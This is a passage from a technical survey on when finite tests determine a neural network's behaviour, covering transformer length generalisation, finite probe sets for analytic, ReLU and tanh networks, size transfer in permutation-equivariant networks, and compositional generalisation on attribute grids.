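For programs in the positive fragment, the length complexity is exponential in the program's size. To show that exponential length is enough, Yang and colleagues translate each program into a logic in which the only way to refer to earlier positions is the phrase "at some earlier position". The condition "at least three a's so far" becomes three nested statements of this form. A constant that takes k bits to write can require about 2^k such statements, so the translation may be exponentially longer than the program. By an older theorem, if any string satisfies a formula in this logic, then so does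 some string of length at most polynomial in the formula's size. If two programs differ on any string, applying the theorem to the formula "exactly one of the two programs accepts" gives a string of at most exponential length on which they differ.

The bound can't be much smaller in general. Among strings of a's, the program #a = 1,000,000 accepts only the one of length one million, so it differs from a program that rejects everything only at that length, even though its constant takes just 20 bits. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can also recognise strings with at least 2^p a's, so it first differs from a network that rejects everything at length 2^p, which is 65,536 letters for 16 bits.

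### An automaton without loops

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives an explicit formula for a length C such that any two transformers in a certain class that agree on all strings of length up to C agree on all strings (Lemma 3.1). Transformers in this class can have any number of layers, but every number in them, including those inside attention, comes from a fixed finite set F. They have no position encodings (extra numbers that mark each position in the string), each position attends only to strictly earlier ones, and the network gives an output at every position.

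The proof depends on the fact that these networks can only accumulate information. A layer can use only which kinds of earlier positions have occurred and how many of each. A sum with too many positive terms overflows to infinity, so counts of r or more all have the same effect, where r is the smallest number of equal positive terms whose sum overflows for every positive value in F. As the string gets longer, the counts, capped at r, never decrease.

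We can therefore track the difference between the two transformers with a finite automaton that can stay in a state as it reads letters but never returns to a state it has left. When the two outputs first differ, the automaton enters a "disagreement" state and stays there.

For example, suppose one transformer outputs 1 once the string has started with *a* and later contained *b*, and the other does so only once another *a* has followed that *b*. Reading the first *a* moves the automaton out of its start state, and further *a*'s leave it where it is. The next *b* moves it to a state where the two transformers disagree. If the string starts with *b*, the automaton moves to a state from which they never disagree.

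In the shortest string on which any two such transformers differ, every letter changes the automaton's state. If a letter left the state unchanged, deleting it would give a shorter string on which the transformers still differ. So if no run can change state more than C times, the shortest string has at most C letters.

Moore's bound for ordinary automata depends on the number of states, while this one depends only on the length of the longest chain of changes, which can be much smaller. The absence of loops also limits what these transformers can compute. For example, the parity machine has to switch back and forth between "even" and "odd", so no transformer of this kind computes parity on strings of every length.

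Henry and colleagues derive two upper limits on the number of changes and let C be the smaller one. The first limit grows in proportion to the number of layers and exponentially with the width of each attention head, the part of a layer that computes one set of attention weights. The second limit doesn't depend on the width at all. If L is the number of layers in the deeper network and s is the number of letters in the alphabet, it is the binomial coefficient

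C₁ = (rL + s)! / ((rL)! · s!).

The bound comes from counting nested statements about earlier positions. Counting up to r takes r nested statements, so L layers need a nesting depth of at most rL. In any string, a record to that depth of which letters have occurred in which contexts can change at most C₁ − 1 times. Entering the disagreement state adds one more change.

Suppose that r·L = 10. Then C₁ is 66 for an alphabet of two letters and about 254 million for 26 letters. Testing the network on every binary string of length up to 66 takes 2^66 runs, or about 7.4 × 10^19, one for each string of length exactly 66. The shorter strings need no runs of their own because the network gives an output at every position, so running it on a string also tests all the shorter strings that the string begins with. At a billion strings per second, the runs would take about 2,300 years. For 26 letters, the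 number of strings has about 360 million digits.

The product r·L would also be much larger than 10 in practice. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, the largest finite number is 65,504 and the smallest positive one is about 6 × 10^−8. If sums are exact before rounding, r is about a trillion, and C₁ is about 6 × 10^23 for a single layer and two letters. Henry and colleagues say their results predict how the required length grows, but the constants are too large to give realistic numbers for particular models.

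Some of this dependence is unavoidable. The paper constructs two transformers, each with two layers and fixed width, in which attention can average at most k positions before it overflows. One outputs 1 at positions 2 to k + 1 and 0 afterwards, and the other outputs 1 at every position from 2 onwards. They agree on every string of up to k + 1 letters and differ at position k + 2. The set F in this example has about 4k numbers, so the length at which a difference first appears grows in proportion to the size of F. A similar construction shows that this length can also grow in proportion to the number of layers.

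The lemma also holds, with a larger C, for layers in which some heads attend only to a fixed number of recent positions. It does not cover position encodings, which are common in language models. Henry and colleagues combine the lemma with a bound on the number of random training strings, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of an exact one.

### Idealised learners and gradient descent

All of these theorems are about which functions differ on a given set of strings. None of them establishes whether gradient descent finds the right function. The learner that Chen and colleagues analyse searches through descriptions in order of complexity, which is far too slow to use. Even for finite automata, finding the smallest automaton that fits the data is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist.

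The impossibility result still applies to practical training. Yang and colleagues give the learner every string up to the chosen length and unlimited computing time. If no computable length is enough under these conditions, none can guarantee success for gradient descent with less data. But the result concerns the worst case, and gradient descent may do well on many ordinary tasks.

Henry's Lemma 3.1 applies however the two networks were found. If a network trained by gradient descent belongs to the class and matches a target in the class on all strings up to length C, it matches the target on every string. The lemma requires the target to be in the class, and majority is not. A transformer that rounds everything to a fixed precision must therefore get majority wrong on some sufficiently long string, however many shorter strings it gets right.

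In experiments, networks often handle strings several times longer than those in training, but not strings of any length. Yang and colleagues cite networks that generalised from length 50 to 150 and others from 40 to 500, and say that performance always degrades eventually. These networks were large enough to express a correct solution. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers had some success with 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain point more training data made little difference.

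Whether transformers generalise to longer inputs depends heavily on the task. Izzo and colleagues cite a study in which transformers learned to copy strings longer than those in training when no symbol occurred twice, but failed when symbols repeated. Whether C-RASP can express a task has been a good predictor of whether they succeed. Transformers also generalise on majority and on brackets of bounded depth, which C-RASP can express but fully rounded transformers can't. C-RASP therefore explains more of what trained transformers do than the class of fully rounded transformers does, but only the smaller class has a computable bound.

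Henry and colleagues trained transformers with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They used three families of tasks:

- detecting whether a string has contained at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's;
- detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred;
- listing which letters have so far followed the current letter.

The experiments used ten random starting points for each setting. Only networks that made no errors on the training strings were then tested on strings five times as long. Harder versions of each task required longer training strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained network had much less influence than the theory allows for.

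For the same total number of training letters, a smaller set of long strings often worked better than a larger set of short ones, because short strings rarely contain every letter or enough blocks to reveal the rule. These experiments test the trend but not the lemma, since the networks gave yes-or-no answers instead of exactly matching outputs, and the comparison of training budgets counted 75% accuracy as success.

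One proof addresses the training process for models that use chain-of-thought, which means they write out intermediate steps and then read them back. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), by Yu Huang, Zixin Wen and colleagues, analyses gradient descent on one-layer transformers trained to track a state through a list of actions.

The kind of action determines how far the learned method extends. If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with rotations of a dial, training on short lists is enough for much longer ones. If the actions are arbitrary shuffles, many different actions lead from one state to the same next state. The network's attention is then less concentrated on the relevant action, and the guarantee covers only lists longer than the training lists by a constant factor. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove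 that the range can still grow in stages if the network repeatedly trains on its own solutions to longer problems.

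## Networks on real-valued inputs identified from finitely many points

A tester can in principle try every string up to a given length, because there are only finitely many. Real-valued inputs, such as a temperature or the angle of a robot's arm, can't all be tried, because there are infinitely many real numbers even between 0 and 1. If the weights can also be any real numbers, the hypothesis class is infinite too. Many architectures nevertheless have a finite determining set, and almost any choice of enough points forms one.

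Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that an analytic network's outputs on finitely many inputs can fix its outputs on all inputs, among networks of the same architecture. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series, which is like a polynomial but may have infinitely many terms. A network is analytic if its neurons apply an analytic function such as sine, tanh or the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−x). The ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner at 0. Suppose an analytic architecture has q weights, and a tester picks 2q + 1 inputs, called probes, at random. With probability 1, any two networks of this architecture that agree on all the probes agree on every input.

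"Almost any choice" leaves exceptions, and some of them are natural choices. For networks with sine neurons, no set of whole-number probes is enough, because sin(x) and sin((1 + 2π)x) agree at every whole number but not at x = 0.5, where the first is 0.48 and the second is −0.48. Random probes avoid such coincidences, but the theorem provides no way to check whether a particular set of probes is enough.

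### Counting dimensions

The result follows from the finite witness theorem, which Amir, Gortler and colleagues proved in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023). They used it to show that 2·n·d + 1 analytic neurons with random weights are enough to tell apart unordered collections of up to n points with d coordinates each, when each neuron's output is summed over the points in a collection.

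For networks, the idea is to compare the dimension of the set of bad probe choices with the dimension of the set of all choices. Take two networks that compute different analytic functions. A probe fails to separate them if their difference is zero at that input. An analytic function that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere, because its power series at a point in that region has only zero coefficients. The difference is not zero everywhere, so its zeros can't fill any region. If an input consists of d numbers, the zeros have dimension at most d − 1. For example, they are isolated points when d = 1 and can be curves when d = 2.

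Now suppose we choose k probes, which takes kd numbers. For one particular pair of networks, the choices that fail to separate them have dimension at most k(d − 1). It takes 2q numbers to describe a pair, so the choices that fail for at least one pair have dimension at most

2q + k(d − 1) = kd + (2q − k).

With k = 2q + 1, this is one less than kd. The bad choices are like a surface in three-dimensional space, so a random choice misses them with probability 1. The full proof also has to rule out sets so irregular that dimensions don't add up in this way.

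A polynomial needs only as many points as it has coefficients, because the difference of two polynomials is a polynomial of the same kind. The difference of two networks usually depends on both sets of weights, which explains the factor of 2. Sarangi and colleagues construct examples in which 2q − 2 or fewer random probes fail with positive probability, so random probes can't do much better in general. The number of probes grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights would need about two billion probes. Complete test suites for automata grow faster, exponentially with the number of extra states.

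### Why ReLU networks have no fixed set

Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, study shallow networks, which have a single layer of m neurons between input and output. They prove that if there are at least two neurons and two inputs, no fixed finite set of points is enough to identify every such ReLU network, because for any finite set there are two different ReLU networks with m neurons that agree on all its points.

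For two inputs x and y, their construction gives the networks

f_ε(x, y) = ReLU(x + εy) + ReLU(x − εy),

one for each small positive number ε. Wherever |x| is larger than ε|y|, the output is 2x if x is positive and 0 if x is negative, so it doesn't depend on ε. It depends on ε only in a thin double wedge around the vertical axis, where |x| is smaller than ε|y| and the output is x + ε|y|.

Suppose we test the networks at all 10,000 points whose coordinates are odd whole numbers between −99 and 99. Every point has |x| at least 1 and |y| at most 99, so it lies outside the wedge if ε is at most 0.01. The networks with ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01 therefore agree at all 10,000 points, but at (0, 90) they output 0.09 and 0.9 respectively. For a finer grid, we can use a thinner wedge. Testing a point on the vertical axis would reveal the difference, but any finite set of points misses some line, and we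 can put the wedge around that line instead.

With one input, three ReLU neurons are enough for a similar construction, which Sarangi and colleagues use to make a function that spikes between two neighbouring probes and is zero everywhere else. Networks that run on an actual computer form a finite class and so have a determining set, but that set may need to include points inside extremely thin wedges and narrow spikes.

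### Sets for a particular ReLU network, and fixed sets for sigmoid and tanh

A finite set can still distinguish one given ReLU network from all others of the same size. In a shallow ReLU network, each neuron creates a fold along the hyperplane where its input is zero (a line if the network has two inputs), and the output is linear between folds. Xia and Xu assume that the given network's m neurons have m different folds. They draw md lines through the input space, each crossing every fold at a separate point. The network's output along each line has m + 1 straight pieces, and they place two test points on each piece. Another network with m neurons can fold at most m times along the line, so it can match all these points only by folding in the same places.

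This takes (2m + 2)·m·d points, which is 24 for two neurons and two inputs, and 202,000 for a hundred neurons and ten inputs. A tester needs to know where the target's folds are to place the points, just as the W-method needs a specification to build its test suite. For the network with ε = 0.001, the set would include points inside its wedge.

For sigmoid and tanh, Xia and Xu construct a single set that works for all shallow networks of a given size, apart from those that a smaller network could replace. The simplest case is a network with one input and one neuron,

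s / (1 + e^−(ax + b)) + c.

Suppose two such networks have weights s, a, b, c and s′, a′, b′, c′. Multiplying their difference by both denominators, which are never zero, gives a combination of 1, e^−ax, e^−a′x and e^−(a + a′)x. A combination of k different exponentials has at most k − 1 zeros unless it is zero everywhere, just like a polynomial with k coefficients. Two different networks therefore agree at no more than three points, so any four points form a determining set.

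With m neurons there can be 2^(2m) exponentials, so the construction uses 2^(2m) points on a line. With several inputs, it repeats this on many lines so that different neurons stay different along at least one of them. For ten neurons and two inputs, the total is about 819 million points. Such a network has 41 weights, so 83 random points are enough by the finite witness theorem, but the larger set is explicit and its guarantee doesn't depend on a random draw.

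### Near-agreement at the probes

All these results require exactly equal outputs, but computers round their outputs. In the following example, two networks differ greatly, yet an ordinary computer would show no difference between their outputs at the probes.

For tanh networks with one input and two neurons, any 16 points are enough, so the 21 points 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1 certainly are. Consider the networks

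g_c(x) = c·[tanh(1000x − 465) − tanh(1000x − 485)].

Each network outputs a narrow bump of height 2c around x = 0.475 and almost zero elsewhere. At x = 0.475, the output is about 1 for c = ½ and about 100 for c = 50. But at the 21 probes the two networks differ by less than 10^−11, and in 32-bit arithmetic both output exactly 0 at every probe.

Amir and colleagues found a related problem with their sums over collections of points. The sums can distinguish any two collections, but the difference between two sums can be arbitrarily small compared with the difference between the collections.

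The bump requires very large weights. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, prove that identification becomes stable if the weights stay within suitable limits. Their theorem covers tanh networks of any depth with P weights, under two conditions:

- every hidden neuron has at least one non-zero incoming weight and at least one non-zero outgoing weight;
- no two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights and added constants, or exactly opposite ones.

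They call such settings of the weights regular, and almost all settings are. Let Ξ be a closed and bounded set of regular settings, and let K be a closed and bounded region of inputs. For almost any 2P + 1 probes in the interior of K, there is a constant δ > 0 such that any two networks with weights in Ξ satisfy

(largest difference at the probes) ≥ δ · (largest difference on K).

So two networks that agree to within 0.001 at the probes agree to within 0.001/δ throughout K. If measurement errors are at most ε and a fitted network matches the measurements to within η, its error on K is at most (ε + η)/δ.

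The proof treats similar and dissimilar networks separately. If two settings of the weights are close together, the outputs at the probes change at some minimum rate as the weights change. If they are far apart, even after allowing for neurons that have merely swapped places or changed sign, the networks must differ at some probe. The largest difference at the probes varies continuously with the weights, and Ξ is closed and bounded, so over all such pairs it has a smallest value a, which is greater than zero. Grohs and Trödler obtain

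δ ≥ (1/L) · min( s/(2√P), a/D ),

where L bounds how fast the network's function changes with its weights, s measures how strongly the outputs at the probes respond to the weights, and D is the diameter of Ξ.

Calculating δ would mean minimising over all pairs of sufficiently different networks in Ξ, and the proof gives no practical way to do that. A tester therefore knows that δ is positive but not how large it is. If Ξ contains the two bump networks above, δ is at most about 10^−13 for those 21 probes, so agreement to within a millionth would guarantee only that the networks differ by less than about ten million. A known limit on how fast the output can change with the input would give a usable bound, but covering the whole input region would then take many more points.

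Rounding also limits how accurate any method can be. Grohs and Trödler cite their earlier result that, for tanh networks with rounded outputs and under certain conditions, the worst-case root-mean-square error of any method that uses N samples is at least proportional to 1/√N. This bound holds until N reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with the network's depth, so a sample size proportional to the number of weights may be far too small.

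### What an identified network proves

Two networks that agree on a determining set agree on every input, but this proves one of them correct only if the other is known to be correct. For example, suppose a supplier installs what should be a copy of a verified controller with q weights. If the copy has the stated architecture and the outputs are exact, agreement at 2q + 1 random probes would prove that it behaves identically to the original on every input. Someone with access to the copy's weights could compare them with the original's instead.

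It is also enough to know that some network in the class produces the correct values at the probes, even if nobody has that network. Suppose we know from physics that a sensor's response has the form s·tanh(ax + b) + c, with unknown constants. An engineer who measures the response exactly at four inputs can fit a one-neuron network to the measurements, and that network will be right on every input.

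For most tasks, nobody knows whether the class contains a correct function, but the stability theorem still gives a weaker guarantee. If some network in Ξ is within e of the target throughout K, then the network in Ξ that best fits the target at the probes is within (1 + 2/δ)·e of the target there. With e = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.201.

Finding the best fit is another problem. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard training methods, one of them a form of gradient descent, converge to the right network from exact data, but only if they start close enough to it.

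Identification could also help to check a specification. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, if inputs and weights are bounded, a second network can estimate any continuous property of the first to any desired accuracy from its outputs at 2q + 1 probes. One such property is the largest output on a region, which would show whether a controller stays within its limit. But they prove only that a suitable second network exists. In experiments, they trained networks to predict the test accuracy of image classifiers from their responses to probes, including the outputs of hidden layers. The predictions had a rank correlation with the true accuracy of between 0.94 and 0.97 on five benchmarks, which is useful for choosing between models but doesn't prove anything about a particular one.

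### Reading the hidden layers

A tester who can read the output of every layer needs far fewer probes. If the neurons apply an invertible function such as tanh, each layer's inputs and outputs give linear equations for its weights. Sarangi and colleagues prove that one more probe than the width of the widest layer is enough for almost all settings of the weights. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has about ten million weights, so the general theorem requires about 20 million probes, but 1,001 are enough with access to the hidden layers. But anyone with that much access can usually read the weights directly.

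For attention layers, a similar method fixes the behaviour on inputs of every length. Consider a layer with a single attention head, in which each position holds d numbers and attends to all positions. One matrix, M, determines the attention scores, and another, W, determines what each position contributes to the average. When an input has one position, its attention weight is 1, so the output depends only on W, and d such inputs determine W. If W is invertible, one further input with d + 1 positions determines the attention weights, and the logarithms of their ratios give linear equations that determine M. Because the layer uses the same two matrices at every length, these d + 1 inputs determine its output on inputs of any length.

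Sarangi and colleagues extend this to stacks of attention layers with up to h heads each. These stacks omit the small networks and normalisation steps in real transformers. If the tester can read every layer, d(2h + 1) + 1 suitable probes identify almost every such stack for inputs of all lengths. For d = 512 and h = 8, that is 8,705 probes with at most 65 positions each. However, the probes consist of freely chosen real numbers, which a person who can only type text into a language model cannot enter.

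## Networks defined for inputs of every size

The attention layers at the end of the previous section use the same two matrices at every length, so their formula relates short inputs to long ones. In many other networks, the number of weights grows with the size of the input. A linear layer that turns n numbers into n numbers has n² weights, which is 4 for n = 2 and 10,000 for n = 100. Training the layer at size 2 determines none of the weights at size 100 unless something relates the two layers.

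Symmetry makes such a relation possible. A layer is equivariant under permutations if rearranging its inputs rearranges its outputs in the same way. Equivariance suits inputs whose order has no meaning, such as measurements of the particles in a box. A function that outputs a single number is invariant if that number stays the same under any rearrangement of the inputs.

### Two coefficients at every size

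Let W_ij be the weight with which input j contributes to output i. Equivariance means that W_ij keeps its value when we apply the same permutation to i and j. Some permutation takes any position to any other, so all the weights with i = j are equal. Some permutation also takes any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the weights with i ≠ j are equal. For every n of at least 2, this leaves two free coefficients, a and b:

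y_i = a·x_i + b·(x_1 + … + x_n).

This is finite generation in the algebraic sense, with the single input (1, 0, …, 0) as the generator. Rearranging it puts the 1 in any other position, and scaling and adding the resulting inputs produces every list of n numbers. The layer preserves these operations, so its output on the generator fixes its output on every list of that size. For example, if a layer at size 2 turns (1, 0) into (5, 3), then b = 3 and a = 2.

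### Why the number of coefficients stops growing

A graph with n nodes is often stored as an n × n table with one entry for each pair of nodes. An equivariant linear layer that turns one such table into another has 8 coefficients for n = 2, 14 for n = 3, and 15 for every larger n. Each weight has four indices, the row and column of an input entry and the row and column of an output entry, and its value depends only on which of the four are equal. Four indices can match in 15 different patterns, all of which occur once n is at least 4.

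Representation stability generalizes this fact. Suppose each size n has a space, such as the space of all n × n tables, and each space is contained in the next. The family of spaces is generated from size d if every element at each larger size is a sum of rearranged copies of elements of size d. Lists of numbers are generated from size 1, and tables from size 2, because a table entry involves at most two positions.

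If no permutation changes a table of weights with n + 1 rows and columns, where n is at least 2, then its top-left n × n corner determines the whole table. This is because some permutation moves each entry outside the corner to a position inside it, and the entry already there must have the same value. Size n + 1 therefore can't have more free coefficients than size n. Since the number of free coefficients is a whole number that never rises as n grows, it must eventually stop changing.

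### Training at one size

In *Any-dimensional equivariant neural networks*, Levin and Díaz (2023) used representation stability to train a network at one size and extend it to all others. Their program solves linear equations to find every equivariant layer at the training size, and training sets the coefficients. For each larger size, the program solves further equations to get the weights. They studied two conditions that relate the sizes.

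Under the weaker condition, called "free", the weights at size n are the top-left corner of the weights at size n + 1, so the layer above keeps the same a and b at every size. If the training size is large enough, this condition allows exactly one extension of the weights, but the extended network can still be badly wrong.

For example, suppose the target is to return the input unchanged. A network's first layer adds the sum of its inputs to each of them, and its second layer subtracts a quarter of the sum of its own inputs. Together they add

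(1 − 1/4 − n/4) · (x_1 + … + x_n)

to each number. At n = 3 this is zero, so the network is exactly right on every input of that size. At n = 100 it subtracts 24.25 times the sum.

The stricter condition, compatibility, also requires that appending zeros to a layer's input only appends zeros to its output. A layer with b ≠ 0 would put b times the sum in the new position, so b has to be 0, and the accidental cancellation in the example can't occur. Levin and Díaz prove that a compatible layer at a large enough training size has exactly one compatible extension to all larger sizes. Compatibility allows fewer networks, because added constants usually have to be zero and the sigmoid is ruled out for turning 0 into ½.

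The networks in these experiments were trained on 3,000 random examples of one size and tested on 1,000 new ones at each of several sizes. Three of the tasks were simple operations on a table: adding up its diagonal, setting everything off the diagonal to zero, and averaging the table with its mirror image. At the training size, the mean squared errors were between 10^−8 and 3 × 10^−8, compared with 7 × 10^−6 to 10^−3 in earlier work. At other sizes, compatible networks did far better than free networks, whose errors were as much as ten billion times larger than at the training size, even when their results there had been excellent.

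Another task was to learn a function of two vectors that depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so its symmetries are rotations and reflections. A compatible network trained in three dimensions had an error of 0.02 in five dimensions. Two earlier designs that other researchers trained directly in five dimensions had errors of 0.009 and 0.04. A free network would have needed training in six dimensions to extend uniquely. Compatibility wasn't enough when the task was to find the direction that a matrix stretches most, where the error rose substantially with the matrix's size.

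### Sum or mean

The algebra does not determine which rule should relate the sizes. Suppose one layer adds b times the sum of the inputs to each input, and a second adds 2b times their mean. With n = 2 inputs, the sum is twice the mean, so the two layers always give the same output and training at that size cannot distinguish them. At n = 100, the coefficient on the sum is b in the first layer and b/50 in the second. If b = 1 and all hundred inputs are 1, the first layer adds 100 to each input and the second adds 2.

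Both layers are equivariant at every size, and so is any layer that adds c(n) times the sum, where c is a function with c(2) = b. Tests at size 3 would distinguish the sum from the mean, but tests at finitely many sizes cannot determine c at all the others, so someone has to choose c using knowledge of the task. Levin and Díaz list learning the relation between sizes from data as an open problem.

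One way to choose the operation is to decide which large inputs count as the same as a given small one. If (3, 5) counts as the same as (3, 5, 0, 0), the sum is suitable because it is 8 for both, while the mean falls from 4 to 2. If (3, 5) counts as the same as (3, 3, 5, 5), the mean is suitable because it stays at 4, while the sum doubles.

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to three standard networks for sets. Each applies one small network to every element, takes the sum, mean or maximum of the results, and applies a second small network to that. The sum version is compatible with appended zeros if the first small network maps 0 to 0. The mean and maximum versions are compatible with duplication instead.

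They trained these networks on sets of one size and tested them on larger ones. Networks with means did best at estimating a property of the distribution each set was drawn from, while networks with maxima did best at finding the distance from the origin to the farthest point, which depends on that point alone. Both operations are compatible with duplication, but which one works better depends on the task.

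### How large the training size has to be

Even with the right rule, the training size can be too small to reveal part of the target. Consider the sum of the products of all triples of inputs, which is x_1x_2x_3 for three numbers and has four terms for four numbers. Rearranging the inputs or appending zeros doesn't change it. With two numbers there are no triples, so the sum is zero and matches the zero function, but the two functions differ at size 3. Under Levin and Díaz's theorem, a network's weights extend uniquely, but its outputs at the training size may still be consistent with several functions at larger sizes.

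Díaz, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2025) show in *Invariant Kernels* that a permutation-invariant polynomial of degree at most m in n variables has the same number of free coefficients for every n of at least m. For degree at most 3, that number is 7, whether the input has three numbers or a million. At n = 2 it is only 6, because the sum of products of three different inputs requires at least three inputs. Without the symmetry, a polynomial of degree at most 3 in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients.

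If appending zeros to an input must not change the output, exact outputs on seven suitable inputs of size 3 determine such a polynomial at every size. Those seven inputs are therefore a finite determining set. When the outputs are noisy, Díaz and colleagues fit the coefficients by least squares to examples that may differ in size. They prove that this method is minimax optimal, meaning that essentially no other method has a smaller worst-case error.

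For functions on graphs, the number of coefficients stops growing at n = 2m, because a product of m edges can involve up to 2m nodes. Shayestehfar (2026), in *Graded Representation Theory of Equivariant Neural Networks*, extends this count to equivariant maps. The input has one number for each set of r items, the output has one number for each set of s items, and the map is a polynomial of degree d. A product of d inputs involves at most rd items, and the output involves s more, so every possible kind of term is present once

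n = rd + s.

This bound is sharp. For the linear layer on lists, r = d = s = 1, which gives n = 2.

A map of degree 2 from edges to nodes has r = 2, d = 2 and s = 1, so the bound is five nodes. There are seven kinds of term, depending on whether the two edges are the same, share a node or are separate, and on where the output node lies. The kind with two separate edges and an output node on neither of them needs five nodes, so training only on four-node graphs gives no information about its coefficient.

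Known stable sizes of this kind depend on a limit on the polynomial degree. A ReLU layer is not a polynomial. Shayestehfar notes that its expansion into polynomials has infinitely many terms, so the formula gives no single training size that covers every term.

### Closeness in a limit

Compatibility guarantees equal outputs only for inputs that count as the same. A network that takes means gives the same output for (3, 5) as for a list of fifty 3s and fifty 5s, but most lists of a hundred numbers aren't repeated copies of a list of two.

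For these other lists, Levin and colleagues prove that outputs are close if the inputs are. Under duplication, we can copy two lists until they have the same length. The distance between them is then the average amount by which we have to change the numbers to turn one list into the other. A list of fifty-one 3s and forty-nine 5s is 0.02 away from (3, 5). If the network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, its outputs on these two lists differ by at most 0.02L. Wittig and colleagues bounded errors on new graphs in much the same way.

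When lists are compared by duplicating their entries, a sequence of growing lists can approach a probability distribution as its limit. The corresponding limit for graphs is a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the strength of the connection between any two points x and y in the interval from 0 to 1. Duplicating every node of a graph leaves its graphon unchanged. Two large graphs that approximate the same graphon are close to each other, so a network that is continuous with respect to this closeness has similar outputs on both.

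How close the outputs are depends on how the graphs are generated. For a suitable message-passing network and two graphs with n and m nodes that sample a smooth graphon on a regular grid, the difference between the outputs is at most proportional to 1/n + 1/m. If the nodes and edges are random, the proven bound on the average difference is proportional to (log n)^(−1/4) + (log m)^(−1/4). Increasing both graphs from a hundred nodes to a hundred million reduces this bound by only about 29%.

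These message-passing networks divide the sum of a node's messages by the number of nodes in the graph. In a ring, every node has two neighbours, so the result goes to zero as the ring grows. The shortest-path networks described earlier avoid this because they take a minimum instead.

Not every layer that runs on graphs of all sizes has such a limit. Some of the 15 terms in the layer for tables are incompatible with duplication even after rescaling. One of them keeps the diagonal and sets every other entry to zero. Duplicating a single node whose table has the entry 1 gives a 2 × 2 table of ones, and applying the term then sets the two off-diagonal entries to zero. If we apply the term before duplicating, all four entries are 1. Levin and colleagues remove such terms to obtain networks that transfer.

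A network that transfers can still be inaccurate. A message-passing network with a proven transfer guarantee did poorly at measuring the density of triangles in a graph, because networks of this kind cannot express that quantity well enough. Levin and colleagues also bound the gap between the training error and the error in the limit, but their bound goes to zero only if both the number and the size of the training examples grow.

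Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) remove the dependence on size with a different assumption in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*. They describe the target as a weighted combination of patterns, such as the frequencies of small subgraphs in a graph. They assume that the weights are the same at every size and that the patterns are scaled so that the average squared error also stays the same. An error of 1% at the training size is then also 1% at every larger size. This approach assumes away the choice between sum and mean and excludes targets with patterns that don't appear at the training size.

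Tahmasebi and Weber then ask how many examples are enough, whatever the size of the training inputs. The answer depends on how quickly the contribution of patterns falls as they become more complex. In one case for sets of single numbers, where the contribution of patterns above degree k falls like 1/k, the error is proportional to 1/(log N)² for N examples. Dividing the error by four therefore requires squaring the number of examples, such as from a million to a trillion. They prove that no other architecture or training method can do better in general. If the contributions fall exponentially and fast enough, the error is close to proportional to 1/N.

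The slow rate comes from requiring one guarantee for all training sizes. They attribute it to generalising to larger sizes, but under their own assumption, moving to a larger size adds no error. If the training size is fixed at two numbers, the error in the same case is proportional to N^(−1/3), so 64 times as many examples divide it by four. At a fixed training size of 100, the exponent is only −1/101.

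## New combinations of familiar components

An input can be new without being larger than anything in the base set. For example, a network that has processed pictures of red cubes, red balls and blue balls may then receive its first blue cube. Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs whose components all occur in the base set but whose combination does not.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this a central question about neural networks in 1988. They argued that human thought is systematic, so that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate commands such as "run twice" into actions such as RUN RUN. In one test, the network sees "jump" only as a command on its own during training, then has to carry out commands like "jump twice". *What makes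 Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) distinguishes systematicity from productivity, which requires length generalisation.

### Nineteen cells out of a hundred

Suppose a system's input consists of two attributes with ten possible values each, so that the possible inputs form a 10-by-10 grid. Suppose also that each attribute contributes separately to the output:

f(i, j) = g(i) + h(j).

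Then f(i, j) = f(i, 1) + f(1, j) − f(1, 1), so the 19 cells in the first row and first column fix the whole grid. For example, if f(1, 1) = 5, f(4, 1) = 9 and f(1, 7) = 6, then f(4, 7) = 10.

Other sets of cells work too. To find out which, we draw a graph with a point for each row and each column, and connect row i to column j if the base set contains the cell (i, j). The base set is a determining set for the additive functions exactly when this graph is connected, meaning there is a path between any two points.

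If the graph is connected, we can calculate any cell by following a path from its row to its column, adding and subtracting in turn. The path from row 4 to column 2, row 9 and column 7 gives

f(4, 7) = f(4, 2) − f(9, 2) + f(9, 7).

If the graph has separate pieces, we can choose one piece, add 1 to g for all its rows and subtract 1 from h for all its columns. Every cell in the base set keeps its value, but some other cells change. Connecting 20 points takes at least 19 lines, so a base set with fewer than 19 cells is not enough.

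A base set can include every row and every column without fixing the values of the remaining cells. In a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the 81 cells in the first nine rows and columns plus the cell (10, 10) cover every attribute value, but the other 18 cells could still take more than one set of values.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to m attributes with d values each. The smallest determining set has m(d − 1) + 1 combinations, which is 46 out of 100,000 for five attributes with ten values each. If combinations are drawn at random, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) draws are enough with probability at least 1 − 1/c. For the same five attributes, 1,661 draws are enough with probability at least 90%. The bound is too loose to be useful for the 10-by-10 grid, where it gives 1,061 draws for 100 cells.

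### An interaction in an untested cell

Now suppose the target is additive except in cell (8, 6), where the correct output is 50 higher than the sum. Statisticians call such a departure an interaction. A tester who observes only the first row and column gets the same 19 values as before and predicts an output for (8, 6) that is 50 too low. Observing all 99 other cells wouldn't reveal the interaction either.

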